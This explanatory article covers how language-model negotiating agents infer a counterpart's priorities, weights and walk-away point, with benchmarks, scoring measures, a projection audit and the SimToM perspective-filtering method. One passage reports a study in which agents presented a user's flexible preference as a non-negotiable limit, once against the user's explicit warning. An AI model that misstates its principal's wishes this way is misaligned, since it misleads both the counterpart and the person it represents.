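# Prompting and scaffolding methods for inferring what another party wants

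## What an agent has to infer about the other party

Language-model agents that negotiate or coordinate on someone's behalf can use prompting and scaffolding methods to infer what another party wants. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads messages, chooses the next step, and carries it out by writing a reply or calling other software. Prompting changes the text the model receives. A scaffold is code and prompts around the model that split a task into steps or add memory or calculation, without retraining it. A negotiating agent needs these methods because the other party seldom says openly what they care about and how much, which is the information the agent needs most.

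Suppose Asha wants to sell a machine and Ben wants to buy one, and each sends an agent to settle the terms. Asha and Ben are principals, the people or organisations that agents act for. For Asha's agent, Ben's agent is the counterpart, the agent on the other side of the conversation who acts for a different principal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes a private channel, where principal and agent exchange briefings, questions and results, and a shared channel, where the two sides talk. The counterpart never sees the private channel. Asha's agent therefore works from Asha's instructions and the shared conversation.

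Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which agents built on its Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, closing 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes beforehand, and the agents did not consult them once trading began.

### Knowledge, weights and the walk-away point

An agent's counterpart model is its estimate of what the other side wants, knows and will accept. An agent can get one of these right while getting another wrong.

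Among other things, an agent has to infer what the other party knows. If the machine is already in Asha's warehouse and could ship tomorrow, Ben's agent may not know that, and may never ask for an early delivery date that Ben would gladly have paid for.

An agent also has to infer the other party's preference weights, the numbers for how much each issue matters to that party. An issue is any term the two sides have to settle, such as price or delivery. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard form, in which a contract's value to a party is a weighted sum over its terms and the weights are private. An agent can know something about the weights without knowing the exact numbers. For example, it may have the top priority right but the rest of the ranking wrong. It may also fail to notice that both sides want the same thing on some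 issue, so *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this separately.

An agent also has to infer the other party's reservation value, the lowest value at which that party prefers a deal to walking away. The party's weights do not determine this value, since two buyers with the same weights can have different reservation values if one of them has a second seller waiting.

Researchers in automated negotiation have worked on these estimates since the late 1990s and call the task opponent modelling. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) defines it as learning about the other side from the offers the agents exchange, and notes that such a model can benefit both parties despite the name. This older field also tries to learn how the opponent bargains. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) lists bidding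 strategy, acceptance strategy and private deadline alongside utility and reserve price.

### Evidence at one remove

Sharing private information can make both sides of a negotiation better off, but as Baarslag and colleagues point out, parties in a competitive setting withhold it for fear that the other side will exploit it. An agent therefore has to infer what the other party wants from its offers. Each offer reveals little, but classical negotiating programs could learn from many of them, since two programs may exchange thousands of bids in under a minute. Two people may exchange as few as ten, and language-model agents are closer to people in this respect. In the 160 test negotiations that Li and colleagues ran, the average conversation lasted about six turns. With so few offers, a language-model agent also has to infer a lot from the other party's words.

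But the words come from Ben's agent, not Ben. If it writes that price matters most to its side, that may be true. Ben may also have told it to hide that he is in a hurry, or it may have misread his briefing, or the briefing may have left out so much that the agent guessed. Asha's agent can't tell which from the sentence alone.

Agents routinely conceal information as part of their job. In a sample briefing from Li and Shi, an agent selling a used car has an asking price of $15,000 and a minimum of $12,000, and must not reveal the minimum or the seller's eagerness. Honest mistakes are also common. In the Anthropic market, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, and another wrote to its counterpart about moving into a new home, which Anthropic believes the model made up.

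Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, measured how often a negotiating agent presented its user's flexible preference to the other side as a fixed limit. Across 11,200 negotiations spanning seven games and eight models, this happened in 2.92% of runs when the agent had only a written description of the user, and in 17.35% when it could consult the user during the negotiation. In one of the runs with consultation, the user called a figure a strong target and warned the agent against inventing a stricter limit, but the agent then told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable. A counterpart that believed this would have put the reservation value too high. The users were themselves language models, so the rates for real people may differ.

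*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) concludes that an agreement does not prove that an agent represented its principal faithfully. Asha's agent in effect has to infer both Ben's wishes and his agent's version of them. Ben's agent accepts or rejects an offer based on its version, but whether Ben is content with the contract when he reads it depends on his actual wishes.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

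Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and reason from them. The term comes from research on primates in the 1970s, and developmental psychology then supplied the standard test. As *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) summarises it, a child must predict what someone will do from a belief that the child knows to be false. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there. A child who answers "in the box" has assumed that Sally knows what the child knows.

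Language models can pass written versions of this test, but that is weak evidence that they can understand a negotiating partner, because of what the test leaves out.

The Sally story contains everything needed to answer its question, since the answer follows from who was in the room when the marble moved. No comparable fact determines Ben's weights. Suppose his agent opens by demanding a low price, early delivery and a long warranty, which is the best outcome for him on every issue. That deal is worth the maximum to Ben whatever his weights are, so the demand by itself gives no information about them. His agent gives evidence of them only when it gives up some of one thing to keep another, and even then a range of weights will fit. Ben's weights are also a matter of degree, whereas the answer in the Sally story is one of two places.

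The Sally story also has a reliable narrator, whereas Ben's agent may not be reliable. Li and colleagues observe that story tests are static, in that nothing the model says changes what it has to infer and no outcome depends on getting it right. In a negotiation, the agent's own offers help determine what evidence it gets next.

A model may also pass a test without doing the reasoning. Stories in many datasets state outright that a character "notices" or "does not notice" something, and models can often succeed by picking up these keywords, according to *SimpleToM* (2024), a benchmark built to avoid this problem. Its stories leave the reader to infer what a character could have perceived, for instance that a shopper cannot see through the side of a crisp can.

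A child who fails the false-belief test answers from their own point of view. A negotiator makes a similar mistake about desires, known as projection, when it assumes that the other party values the same things it does.

### Recognition and application

An agent needs both to recognise the other party's mental state, which means naming it correctly, and to apply that knowledge by using it to predict behaviour or choose an action. If an agent notes in its reasoning that the other party is in a hurry but then haggles over price as though they were not, it has recognised their priority but failed to apply it.

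A model can be much better at inferring what someone knows or believes than at predicting what they will do. Saxena and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on the SimpleToM questions. It identified what a character knew or believed in 99.4% of cases, but predicted what the character would do next in only 28.9%. Each question offered two answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%, and the model therefore tended to choose the wrong action. Its combined score of 51.5% hid both the near-perfect result on beliefs and the below-chance result on actions.

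That is the study's most extreme result. Across its three models, the gap between recognition and application ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points on SimpleToM but never exceeded 8.5 points on OpenToM. On a third benchmark, one model did better at application than at recognition. All three models are small (7 to 20 billion parameters), and the study leaves open whether the gap persists in frontier models. Because the results vary this much, a test of recognition cannot stand in for a test of application, and an agent's builder has to measure the gap in that agent.

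Other researchers make the same distinction under other names. *Position* (2024), which criticizes theory-of-mind benchmarks, separates literal from functional theory of mind and reports that, in simple games with simple partners, either can be good while the other is poor. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a knowing-doing gap between what models predict in words and how they act. In bargaining, Cosentino and colleagues found that agents given a ranked list of the other side's priorities usually identified them early and correctly in their reasoning, but did not reliably win better terms as a result.

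### A sale with fixed numbers

For example, Asha's agent and Ben's agent have to settle the price of the machine, the delivery date and the length of the warranty. Asha prefers a high price, late delivery and a short warranty, and Ben prefers the reverse of each. Each party values an issue at 1 at the end it prefers, 0 at the other end, and proportionately in between. The weights are as follows.

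| Issue | Asha's weight | Ben's weight (hidden from Asha's agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Warranty | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Delivery | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Write *p*, *w* and *d* for how far price, warranty and delivery go Asha's way, each between 0 and 1. Then

Asha's value = 0.6*p* + 0.3*w* + 0.1*d*

Ben's value = 0.2(1 − *p*) + 0.3(1 − *w*) + 0.5(1 − *d*)

If the agents split every issue in the middle, all three variables equal 0.5 and each side gets 0.5. Both can do better than this seemingly fair split if Asha gets her full price (*p* = 1), Ben gets early delivery (*d* = 0), and the warranty stays in the middle. Asha then gets 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 and Ben gets 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65, because each has given way on the issue that matters less to them.

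| Deal | Asha | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every issue in the middle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Full price, early delivery, middling warranty | 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.40 |
| Low price, late delivery, middling warranty | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The second deal is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no change can help one side without hurting the other. Ben could gain more only from a lower price or a longer warranty. Either would leave Asha worse off, and Ben would lose more by compensating her than he had gained. The third deal makes the same trade in the wrong direction and leaves both of them worse off than the even split.

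If Asha's agent projects her weights onto Ben, it can't recognize the good deal. Any gain for her appears to be an equal loss for him, so their values for every possible deal appear to add up to 1. The package worth 0.65 to Ben looks as if it were worth 0.25 to him, so the agent would expect him to refuse and might never offer it. Ben's reservation value also matters. If he would walk away from anything below 0.6, he would reject the even split but accept the trade.

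Current agents reach agreements that could be better for one party without being worse for the other. In the five-issue negotiations of Li and colleagues, 96.2% of pairs reached agreement, but only 0.7% of the agreements were Pareto-efficient, compared with 1.1% for packages drawn at random from those acceptable to both sides.

### The order of work

To help Asha's agent find the better deal, its builder first measures how accurately it infers Ben's preferences, using trial negotiations where the builder knows how much Ben really values each issue. Perspective filtering removes whatever Ben does not know from the context before the model answers a question about what he thinks or will do. A belief record, kept outside the model's running text, stores what each party knows, believes or wants. An opponent-modelling module keeps probabilities over Ben's possible preferences and updates them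 by Bayes' rule after each offer or statement. Where nobody can list the issues in advance, the agent can instead keep several written hypotheses about what Ben wants and reweigh them as he responds. It can also ask Ben clarifying questions about anything his offers have left unclear. The agent then has to use its estimate of Ben's preferences to choose its own offers, which may take a separate step that scores possible deals against that estimate. Finally, the builder tests the whole system on unfamiliar counterparts and issues to find out whether the improvement is real.

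## Measuring how well the agent reads the other side

A builder who wants to improve an agent's counterpart model first has to measure its accuracy. To do this, the builder runs trial negotiations between invented principals and sets their preferences in advance, so that the agent's inferences can be checked against them. Records of real negotiations are little help because they seldom show what the other party actually wanted.

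### A test with known answers

For the sale of the machine, the builder writes one private sheet for Asha and one for Ben, each with that party's weights and reservation value. Each agent sees its own sheet and the list of issues, and the two negotiate until they agree or give up. The builder then saves the transcript so that it can't be changed, and asks Asha's agent for its counterpart model. The questions cover Ben's top priority, his full ranking, a weight for each issue, any issue on which both sides want the same outcome, his reservation value, and the agent's confidence in its answers. Ben's sheet supplies the correct answers.

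Freezing the transcript keeps the evidence the same across tests. If the builder reran the negotiation after every prompt change, Ben's agent might reveal more in one run than in another, and a higher score could come from the conversation rather than the prompt. But a frozen transcript can't show whether a new method gets the other side to reveal better evidence, so a builder who wants the agent to ask questions also needs fresh negotiations.

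The builder can also test the agent on only part of the transcript. *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation* (2022) describes a model that ranks the other side's priorities from a partial dialogue. Asking an agent the same questions after each turn shows how soon it works out what matters to the other side.

The wording of the questions has to stay fixed too. *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on written negotiations in which two people divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip. GPT-4 correctly identified a person's high, medium and low preferences in 62.77% of cases when one prompt contained all three questions, 40.01% when each question had its own prompt, and 20.10% when the prompt asked for a single ranking. A builder who rewords the questions while adding a scaffold could easily mistake the effect of the wording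 for that of the scaffold.

Some of the trial counterparts should also be allowed to mislead. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) reports high accuracy for its Bayesian estimator, but it assumes that everyone speaks sincerely and lists bluffing as future work. A score earned against honest counterparts may not carry over to counterparts told to conceal something.

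### Scoring the answers

The simplest measure is top-priority accuracy, the share of trials in which the agent names the issue that matters most to the other party. Random guessing would be right a third of the time with three issues and a fifth of the time with five, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing the number of issues.

A ranking contains more information than its first item. Kendall's tau, written τ, compares the reported ranking with the true one, pair by pair:

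τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Here *C* is the number of pairs of issues in the right order and *D* the number in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1, a fully reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. Ben's true order is delivery, warranty, price. Suppose Asha's agent reports warranty, delivery, price. It correctly puts delivery and warranty above price, but wrongly puts warranty above delivery. Two of the three pairs are right and one is wrong, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

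Rankings ignore how much more one issue matters than another. To capture that, the builder can measure the mean squared error of the scores the agent assigns to the issues. For each issue, the builder subtracts the true weight from the agent's score and squares the difference, then averages the squares across issues. The table applies all three measures to four possible reports about Ben, whose true weights are 0.2 for price, 0.3 for warranty and 0.5 for delivery.

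| Reported weights (price, warranty, delivery) | Top priority | τ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | Right | 0.33 | 0.007 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | Wrong | 0.33 | 0.027 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (Asha's own weights) | Wrong | −1.00 | 0.107 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | None named | None | 0.016 |

The top two reports have the same τ, although only one of them would lead Asha's agent to offer early delivery first. The bottom report shows a weakness of squared error. Its equal weights don't help the agent choose what to trade, yet they score better than the report that puts warranty first, because squared error penalizes a confident mistake more than an uncommitted guess. A builder who tracked only squared error might therefore reward an agent for hedging.

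The reservation value needs its own measure, usually the absolute error between the estimate and the true value. The direction of the error is also worth recording, because errors of the same size can lead to different mistakes. If Ben's reservation value is 0.6 and Asha's agent estimates it at 0.5, the agent will wrongly predict that he will accept the even split. If it estimates 0.7, it will wrongly rule out the package worth 0.65 to him.

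The deals need scoring too. The share of joint value lost is the gap between the highest possible total and the total the parties reached, divided by the highest possible total. In the sale the highest total is 1.40, so the even split, with a total of 1.00, loses 0.40/1.40, or 29%. Pareto efficiency is a different measure, because a Pareto-efficient deal can still lose joint value. If Asha got her way on every issue, she would have 1 and Ben 0, which is Pareto-efficient but also loses 29%.

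### The "Mind or Message?" audit

The fullest application of this procedure to language-model agents is *Mind or Message?*, a September 2026 preprint. Li and colleagues generated 40 scenarios, framed as job offers or supplier contracts, with five issues in each and five possible settlements per issue. Each side could gain up to 100 points. Two issues mattered much more to one side than the other, which allowed a profitable trade. On one issue the sides had equal and opposite interests, on another they wanted the same thing, and the fifth mattered little to either. Each scenario had 3,125 possible contracts, few enough for a program to score them all and find every Pareto-efficient one.

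Models from two families negotiated each scenario four times, for a total of 160 negotiations. They swapped seats, and in each seating they negotiated once under instructions to describe their priorities truthfully and once with permission to misrepresent them. Li and colleagues then froze the transcripts and ran 2,880 probes on them, each requesting a model of the counterpart under one of nine conditions.

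As the previous section reported, 96.2% of pairs reached agreement, but only 0.7% of the agreements were Pareto-efficient. The second figure alone could seem too harsh, because it counts near misses as failures. Cosentino and colleagues instead measured how far each deal was from the nearest efficient contract. In their car sales, agents with no information about the other side's preferences reached deals that were 0.084 away on average, on a scale where each party's value runs from 0 at its walk-away point to 1 at its ideal outcome.

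To judge whether their agents had achieved anything by negotiating, Li and colleagues compared each deal's score with the average across all contracts that both sides would prefer to walking away. The parties could expect this average if they refused bad deals but otherwise chose at random.

| Outcome | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-efficient | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
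| Shared-interest issue settled as both sides wanted | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The agents saved more joint value than blind choice would have (95% interval 2.4 to 5.1 percentage points), but the data show no difference on the other two outcomes. The result on the shared-interest issue is the most informative, because neither side has to give anything up to get it right. Deception does not explain much of the loss. Pairs told to be truthful lost 19.5% of the joint value and pairs allowed to mislead lost 21.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

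The agents' models of their counterparts were better than chance but poor. Agents named the other side's top priority in 51.2% of cases, against 20% by chance. Their rankings had an average τ of 0.491, equivalent to putting about seven and a half of the ten pairs of issues in the right order. They recognised the shared-interest issue as shared only 36.9% of the time.

The agent's estimates of its counterpart's reservation value were off by 22.9 points out of 100. An agent that answered "50" every time would have been off by only 20, because the scenario generator set every reservation value at 30% of the party's maximum. When Li and colleagues told the agent that its counterpart was a senior negotiator, the estimates rose by 1.10 points and the errors by 1.09, which suggests that nearly all the estimates were already too high. An agent with this bias would tend to offer more than it needed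 to.

The agents also could not tell when they were wrong. Their stated confidence averaged 0.537 when they had the top priority right and 0.520 when they had it wrong, and it always stayed between 0.35 and 0.65. A scaffold that has the agent ask the other side a question whenever it reports low confidence would therefore trigger questions at nearly random moments.

Li and colleagues also asked each agent what its counterpart believed about it. For example, Asha's agent would predict what Ben's agent thinks Asha's top priority is. These predictions matched the counterpart's reported belief 72.5% of the time, even though those beliefs were correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the two agents form similar impressions from the same conversation, whether or not those impressions are true. A test that checked only whether the agents agreed about each other would therefore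 count their shared mistakes as successes.

None of this is visible in the transcripts. The agents took turns, made concessions and reached a deal, following the negotiation format throughout. Suppose that Asha also wants early delivery, to clear space in her warehouse, and the agents settle on a date in the middle. Each principal receives a contract above their reservation value and has no reason to complain, because neither knows that the other would have welcomed an earlier date. Acceptance rates and satisfaction ratings would both look good, and only someone with both private sheets could see the loss.

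### The projection test

An agent that misses the other side's top priority half the time may simply have too little evidence, or it may be filling the gaps with its own preferences. Li and colleagues separated these explanations by changing the agent's own payoff sheet and nothing else:

1. They took a frozen transcript and gave it to a reader who had not taken part in the negotiation but had a stake of its own in deals of this kind. They did not use the original negotiator, because a new payoff sheet would have clashed with the offers it had already made.
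2. In the "mirror" condition, they gave the reader a payoff sheet with the same weights as those of the party it had to describe.
3. In the "inverse" condition, they gave the reader the same transcript with a sheet opposed to that party's preferences.
4. They asked for the same counterpart model in both conditions and compared the answers.

The reader named the right top priority in 66.6% of mirror cases and 51.6% of inverse cases, a gap of 15 percentage points (95% interval 10.9 to 19.1). The average τ fell from 0.554 to 0.435. A reader that relied only on the transcript would answer the same way in both cases, because its own preferences carry no information about the party in the transcript.

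The mirror readers scored higher because projecting their own preferences happened to give the right answer. Li and colleagues warn that trials between parties with similar preferences will make an agent look more perceptive than it is. They recommend reporting accuracy separately for pairs with similar preferences and pairs with opposed ones. In the sale, Asha and Ben rank the issues in opposite orders, so projection would give Asha's agent the worst possible τ.

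The reader projects its own priorities onto the other side only partly, though. It was not right every time in the mirror condition, as it would have been if it had copied its own sheet, and it could not have reached 51.6% in the inverse condition without using the transcript. With an ordinary payoff sheet it scored 53.8%, close to the inverse result, probably because the two sides had different top priorities in every scenario, so an ordinary negotiator already has to overcome a misleading sheet.

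Other irrelevant changes had less effect. Rewriting one party's messages in an assertive or an accommodating tone, with the offers unchanged, changed top-priority accuracy by 5.3 points, with higher accuracy for the assertive version. Describing the party as senior or junior did not change accuracy, although the senior label raised the estimated reservation value.

These results come from a single preprint by a little-known group, DailyAdvance, and the preprint does not name the two model families. The gap was between 13.8 and 17.5 points whichever family had written the transcript and whichever seat it had occupied, but it may still be specific to the one model that answered all 2,880 probes. Builders should run the test on their own agent before assuming that it projects to the same degree. The test requires only saved transcripts and two extra payoff sheets.

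### Other measurements

Earlier tests also found that models were much worse than humans at reading priorities. Chan and colleagues tested models from 2023 and got their best result from GPT-4 when it was told to think step by step. It identified a speaker's preferences in 63.29% of cases, and what the speaker believed about the other person's preferences in 58.18%. Three graduate students scored 91.14% on both. GPT-4 tracked a speaker's preferences correctly through an entire conversation in only 17.72% of dialogues, compared with 75.44% for the students. A common error was naming an item at random when the speakers had not yet revealed any preference and the correct answer was "not given".

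These percentages aren't directly comparable with the audit's, because Chan and colleagues scored the models against what human annotators had concluded from the dialogue so far, not against the speakers' actual preferences. Their benchmark therefore measures how well a model understands what people have revealed. They acknowledge that it is also passive, since the model only reads other people's negotiations.

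*Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) likewise used dialogues between people. GPT-4 was the best of the tested models at inferring the other party's priorities, and the smaller open models mostly did no better than a rule that always gave the most common answer. Accuracy improved as the models read more of the conversation, but they became worse at answering questions about their own side's preferences, which appeared at the start of the prompt. A builder should therefore check that an agent can still correctly state its principal's priorities at the end of a long negotiation.

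More recent models' estimates improve less as a negotiation goes on. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in haggling over a single price. Their counterpart was a simulator that chose its offers by a fixed probabilistic rule and used a language model only to put them into words. Each simulated counterpart had a hidden reservation price, a degree of urgency, and a stance that was conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The models estimated all three in every round. For every frontier model, the combined error stayed flat or grew over ten rounds, and most of that error came from the stance estimates.

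These results may differ from those of Kwon and colleagues because the available evidence is of a different kind. Campers who want firewood tend to say so and explain why, whereas the same price offer could come from a patient buyer with a low limit or a hard bargainer with a high one.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models with similar deal rates captured very different shares of the surplus, the gap between the two sides' reservation prices. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the feasible deals and captured 52% of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and captured 69%. More accurate beliefs did not guarantee better prices. Grok 4.20 had the lowest error in its beliefs and captured 60%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest error and captured 64%.

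Zhang and colleagues had programmed the counterpart, so they could calculate what a perfect reasoner would believe after each offer and give the agent those probabilities. If an agent's results improve, poor inference was holding it back. The correct probabilities closed 18% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and the best strategy the researchers could compute, and 1% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with them than with its own beliefs. A builder with a simulated counterpart can run the same check before trying to improve how the agent models the other side. The figures apply only to bargaining over one price, where the parties can't trade one issue for another and the agent has no ranking of issues to infer.

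### How people do on the same task

People make similar mistakes. In *Negotiating Deals* (2014), a review for policymakers, the psychologist De Dreu describes negotiators as filling gaps in their information from their own perspective. Thompson and Hastie's *Social perception in negotiation* (1990) found that many negotiators did not realise when their interests were completely compatible with the other side's, and settled for worse agreements as a result. Li and colleagues included a shared-interest issue in every scenario to test for this error, called the incompatibility bias.

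Thompson and Hastie distinguish incompatibility error from fixed-sum error, the assumption that one side's gain must be the other's loss. Asha's agent makes a fixed-sum error when it assumes that Ben weighs the issues as she does and so overlooks the trade of price for delivery. It would make an incompatibility error if Asha and Ben both wanted early delivery but it assumed that Ben wanted it late. The two errors appeared unrelated in the human data, so a builder should test for both.

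Thompson's simulation, which has eight issues, two of them compatible, provides a rough human benchmark. According to *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2017), a teaching article, 39% of pairs failed to agree on the outcome they both preferred for at least one of the two compatible issues. The language-model agents missed their single compatible issue in 76.6% of deals. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the human pairs failed about half as often even though they had two compatible issues to miss instead of one.

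People also seem to learn more during a negotiation. In *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie report that negotiators start with the fixed-sum assumption but that many become less biased and discover joint gains along the way. In their 1990 study, people who learned about the other side's interests early earned more than those who learned late.

Neutral observers may be better than negotiators at spotting shared interests. In an experiment in *They saw a negotiation*, people with no stake in a negotiation were more likely to detect compatible interests than those taking part. Li and colleagues found no such advantage for an outside reader, which recognised the shared-interest issue in 35.0% of cases, against 36.9% for the negotiators. But their outside reader always had its own payoff sheet, so it was not neutral in the same sense. Li and colleagues suggest having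 the agent commit to a hypothesis about the other side before it sees its own sheet, but they did not test this.

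## Showing the model only what the other party knows

If an agent's own pay-off sheet distorts its estimate of the other side, its builder can try removing the sheet. This is a form of perspective filtering, which removes whatever the other party does not know. The method comes from research on stories like that of Sally and Anne, where it keeps a model from assuming that a character knows something only the reader knows. A negotiating agent can likewise assume that the other party knows its principal's secrets. But the agent also has to work out what the other party wants, and filtering helps much less with that.

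### The two requests in SimToM

Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, introduced the best-known version, a prompting method named SimToM. It sends two separate requests to the same model:

1. The first request contains the story and asks which events a named character knows about. It leaves out the question that the model will eventually have to answer.
2. The second request contains only the events from the first answer. It tells the model that it is the character and asks the question. The original story does not appear.

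In one example, a woman steams whole milk for a latte. While she isn't looking, a man swaps it for oat milk. She adds cinnamon, and the customer takes the drink. A model that reads the whole story and reasons step by step often answers that she believes the customer got oat milk, because that is what the cup contains. In SimToM's first request, the model lists the events the woman knows about and leaves out the swap, since she did not see it. The second request includes only the listed events, so the model has no reason to answer "oat milk".

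The design follows simulation theory, a view in philosophy and cognitive science that people understand each other by imagining they hold the other person's beliefs and desires, then considering what they themselves would think or do. Its main rival, theory-theory, holds that people reason from general rules, for example that someone sees whatever is in front of them if nothing blocks the view. Wilf and colleagues don't take a side, and they borrow from both. For one of their benchmarks, the first request includes rules such as that a character knows about everything that happens in a room while they are in it. They also leave out part of simulation theory, because they ask the model which events the character knows about but not what the character wants.

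### Results with the models of 2023

Wilf and colleagues tested SimToM on two sets of stories. ToMi has short template stories in which people move objects between containers, and BigToM has more natural stories that GPT-4 wrote. Every question offers two answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Models could score much lower because they often gave the object's real location, and the Llama models sometimes declined to answer. The table shows accuracy on the questions where a character holds a false belief.

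| Model and benchmark | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ToMi | 67.25% | 34.00% | 81.00% |
| GPT-3.5, BigToM | 41.00% | 56.25% | 70.50% |
| GPT-4, ToMi | 25.50% | 74.25% | 87.75% |
| GPT-4, BigToM | 89.00% | 93.25% | 92.00% |
| Llama 2 13B, ToMi | 39.25% | 16.50% | 35.50% |

With SimToM, GPT-3.5 improved on both ToMi and BigToM. GPT-4 improved greatly on ToMi but hardly changed on BigToM, where it had little room to improve and may also have had an advantage because it wrote the stories. Llama 2 13B did slightly worse on ToMi with SimToM than with a direct question.

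### Which part of the method matters

Wilf and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time, using GPT-3.5 throughout. These scores are again for false-belief questions.

| Version | ToMi | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 67.25% | 41.00% |
| Two requests, with general reasoning in the first | 31.75% | 37.25% |
| Filtering and answering in one request | 58.75% | 50.75% |
| SimToM | 81.00% | 70.50% |
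| SimToM with worked examples of filtering | 85.50% | 90.50% |
| Filter written by people | 96.00% | 96.00% |

When a single request asked the model to filter the story and then answer, it scored lower on ToMi than with a direct question and kept only a third of the gain on BigToM. The full story was still in the context when the model answered, and the model tended to report the true state of affairs. Splitting the work into two requests did not help by itself either. When general step-by-step reasoning replaced the filter, the model scored lower on both benchmarks than with a direct question.

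In the last version, four paid annotators filtered the stories. They received the same instructions as the model, did not see the question, and could only keep or delete parts of the story. GPT-3.5 got 96% right with their filtered stories, so most of its remaining errors under SimToM came from bad filtering.

Most of SimToM's advantage over step-by-step reasoning on ToMi's false-belief questions seems to come from the rules in its prompt about who knows what in a room, which weakens the case for withholding part of the story. The main step-by-step prompt lacked these rules. When Wilf and colleagues added them, accuracy on those questions rose from 34% to 78.75%, only 2.25 points below SimToM. They argue that the rules did not inflate their results, and adding the rules to the direct question did make little difference (71.5% with them, 67.25% without). Across all ToMi question types, SimToM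 kept a larger lead over the step-by-step prompt with rules, 72.8% to 66.6%.

### Results with newer models

*Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared SimToM with step-by-step reasoning on four models from late 2025 and early 2026, using BigToM and two harder benchmarks. Hi-ToM has questions about nested beliefs, up to what A thinks B thinks C thinks D believes. In FanToM, people join and leave a conversation, so each has heard a different part of it. In each cell, the first figure is for step-by-step reasoning and the second is for SimToM.

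| Model | BigToM | Hi-ToM | FanToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.00 → 99.00 | 77.75 → 89.75 | 87.96 → 93.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.75 → 98.00 | 92.25 → 91.25 | 83.02 → 85.49 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.25 → 94.75 | 90.50 → 90.75 | 81.48 → 86.11 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 93.25 → 88.00 | 76.00 → 83.75 | 68.83 → 75.31 |

On BigToM, where GPT-3.5 had gained so much, filtering no longer helps, and it lowers Gemma 4's score by more than five points. It still helps all four models on FanToM, which is also the most like a negotiation because what people know depends on which messages they heard. But the gains there are modest. Of FanToM's 324 questions, Gemini answered eight more correctly with filtering, and GPT-5.4 answered 17 more. GPT-5.4 also used about 4,000 tokens per FanToM question with SimToM, compared with 900 for step-by-step reasoning.

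Other results are mixed too. *UniToMBench* (2025) reports the most consistent gains for OpenAI's models, while Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 27B got worse at some tasks, particularly stories that develop over several interactions. Saxena and colleagues compare several prompts, including one they call SimToM, but its second request still contains the whole story, so their results do not test the effect of withholding information.

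Training a model to reason at length before it answers may not remove the need for this filtering. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models trained this way generally do no better on theory-of-mind tasks than their counterparts without this training. DeepSeek-R1, for example, did not outperform DeepSeek-V3. Longer reasoning was associated with more failures, and limiting its length improved accuracy.

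### Telling the model what the other party does not know

Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, found that the simpler method of leaving the private information in the prompt and telling the model that the other party doesn't have it can fail badly. In their word game, two teammates share four secret keywords. Each turn, one teammate gives hints meant to lead the other to one of 24 possible three-digit codes, while an eavesdropper who can't see the keywords tries to guess the same code.

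Lupu and colleagues asked the model giving the hints to predict the eavesdropper's guess. Models including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking predicted a correct guess in nearly every turn, although the eavesdropper was right only about 52% of the time. They did so even in the first turn, when the eavesdropper has no earlier hints to study and only a one in 24 chance of guessing correctly. Only Llama 3.1 70B, an older model not trained for extended thinking, avoided the error. The other models' predictions remained wrong when the prompt stressed that the eavesdropper did not know the keywords.

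The experiment by Lupu and colleagues shows that, at least in the models they tested, an instruction to ignore private information is no substitute for removing it. They did not try removing the keywords from the prompt, so the experiment does not show how much removal would help. A builder who prefers the instruction because it takes less work should test it first.

### Filtering by time and by access

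In SimToM the model decides for itself what a character knows. Other methods give it a more explicit basis for that decision.

*TimeToM* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) numbers the sentences or utterances and records which ones each character was present for. Suppose Ben's agent has seen all eight messages in a negotiation, and Ben's finance manager joined at the fifth. To infer what the manager thinks Ben's agent believes, the method takes the messages both have seen, 5 to 8, and asks the model what Ben's agent would believe from those messages.

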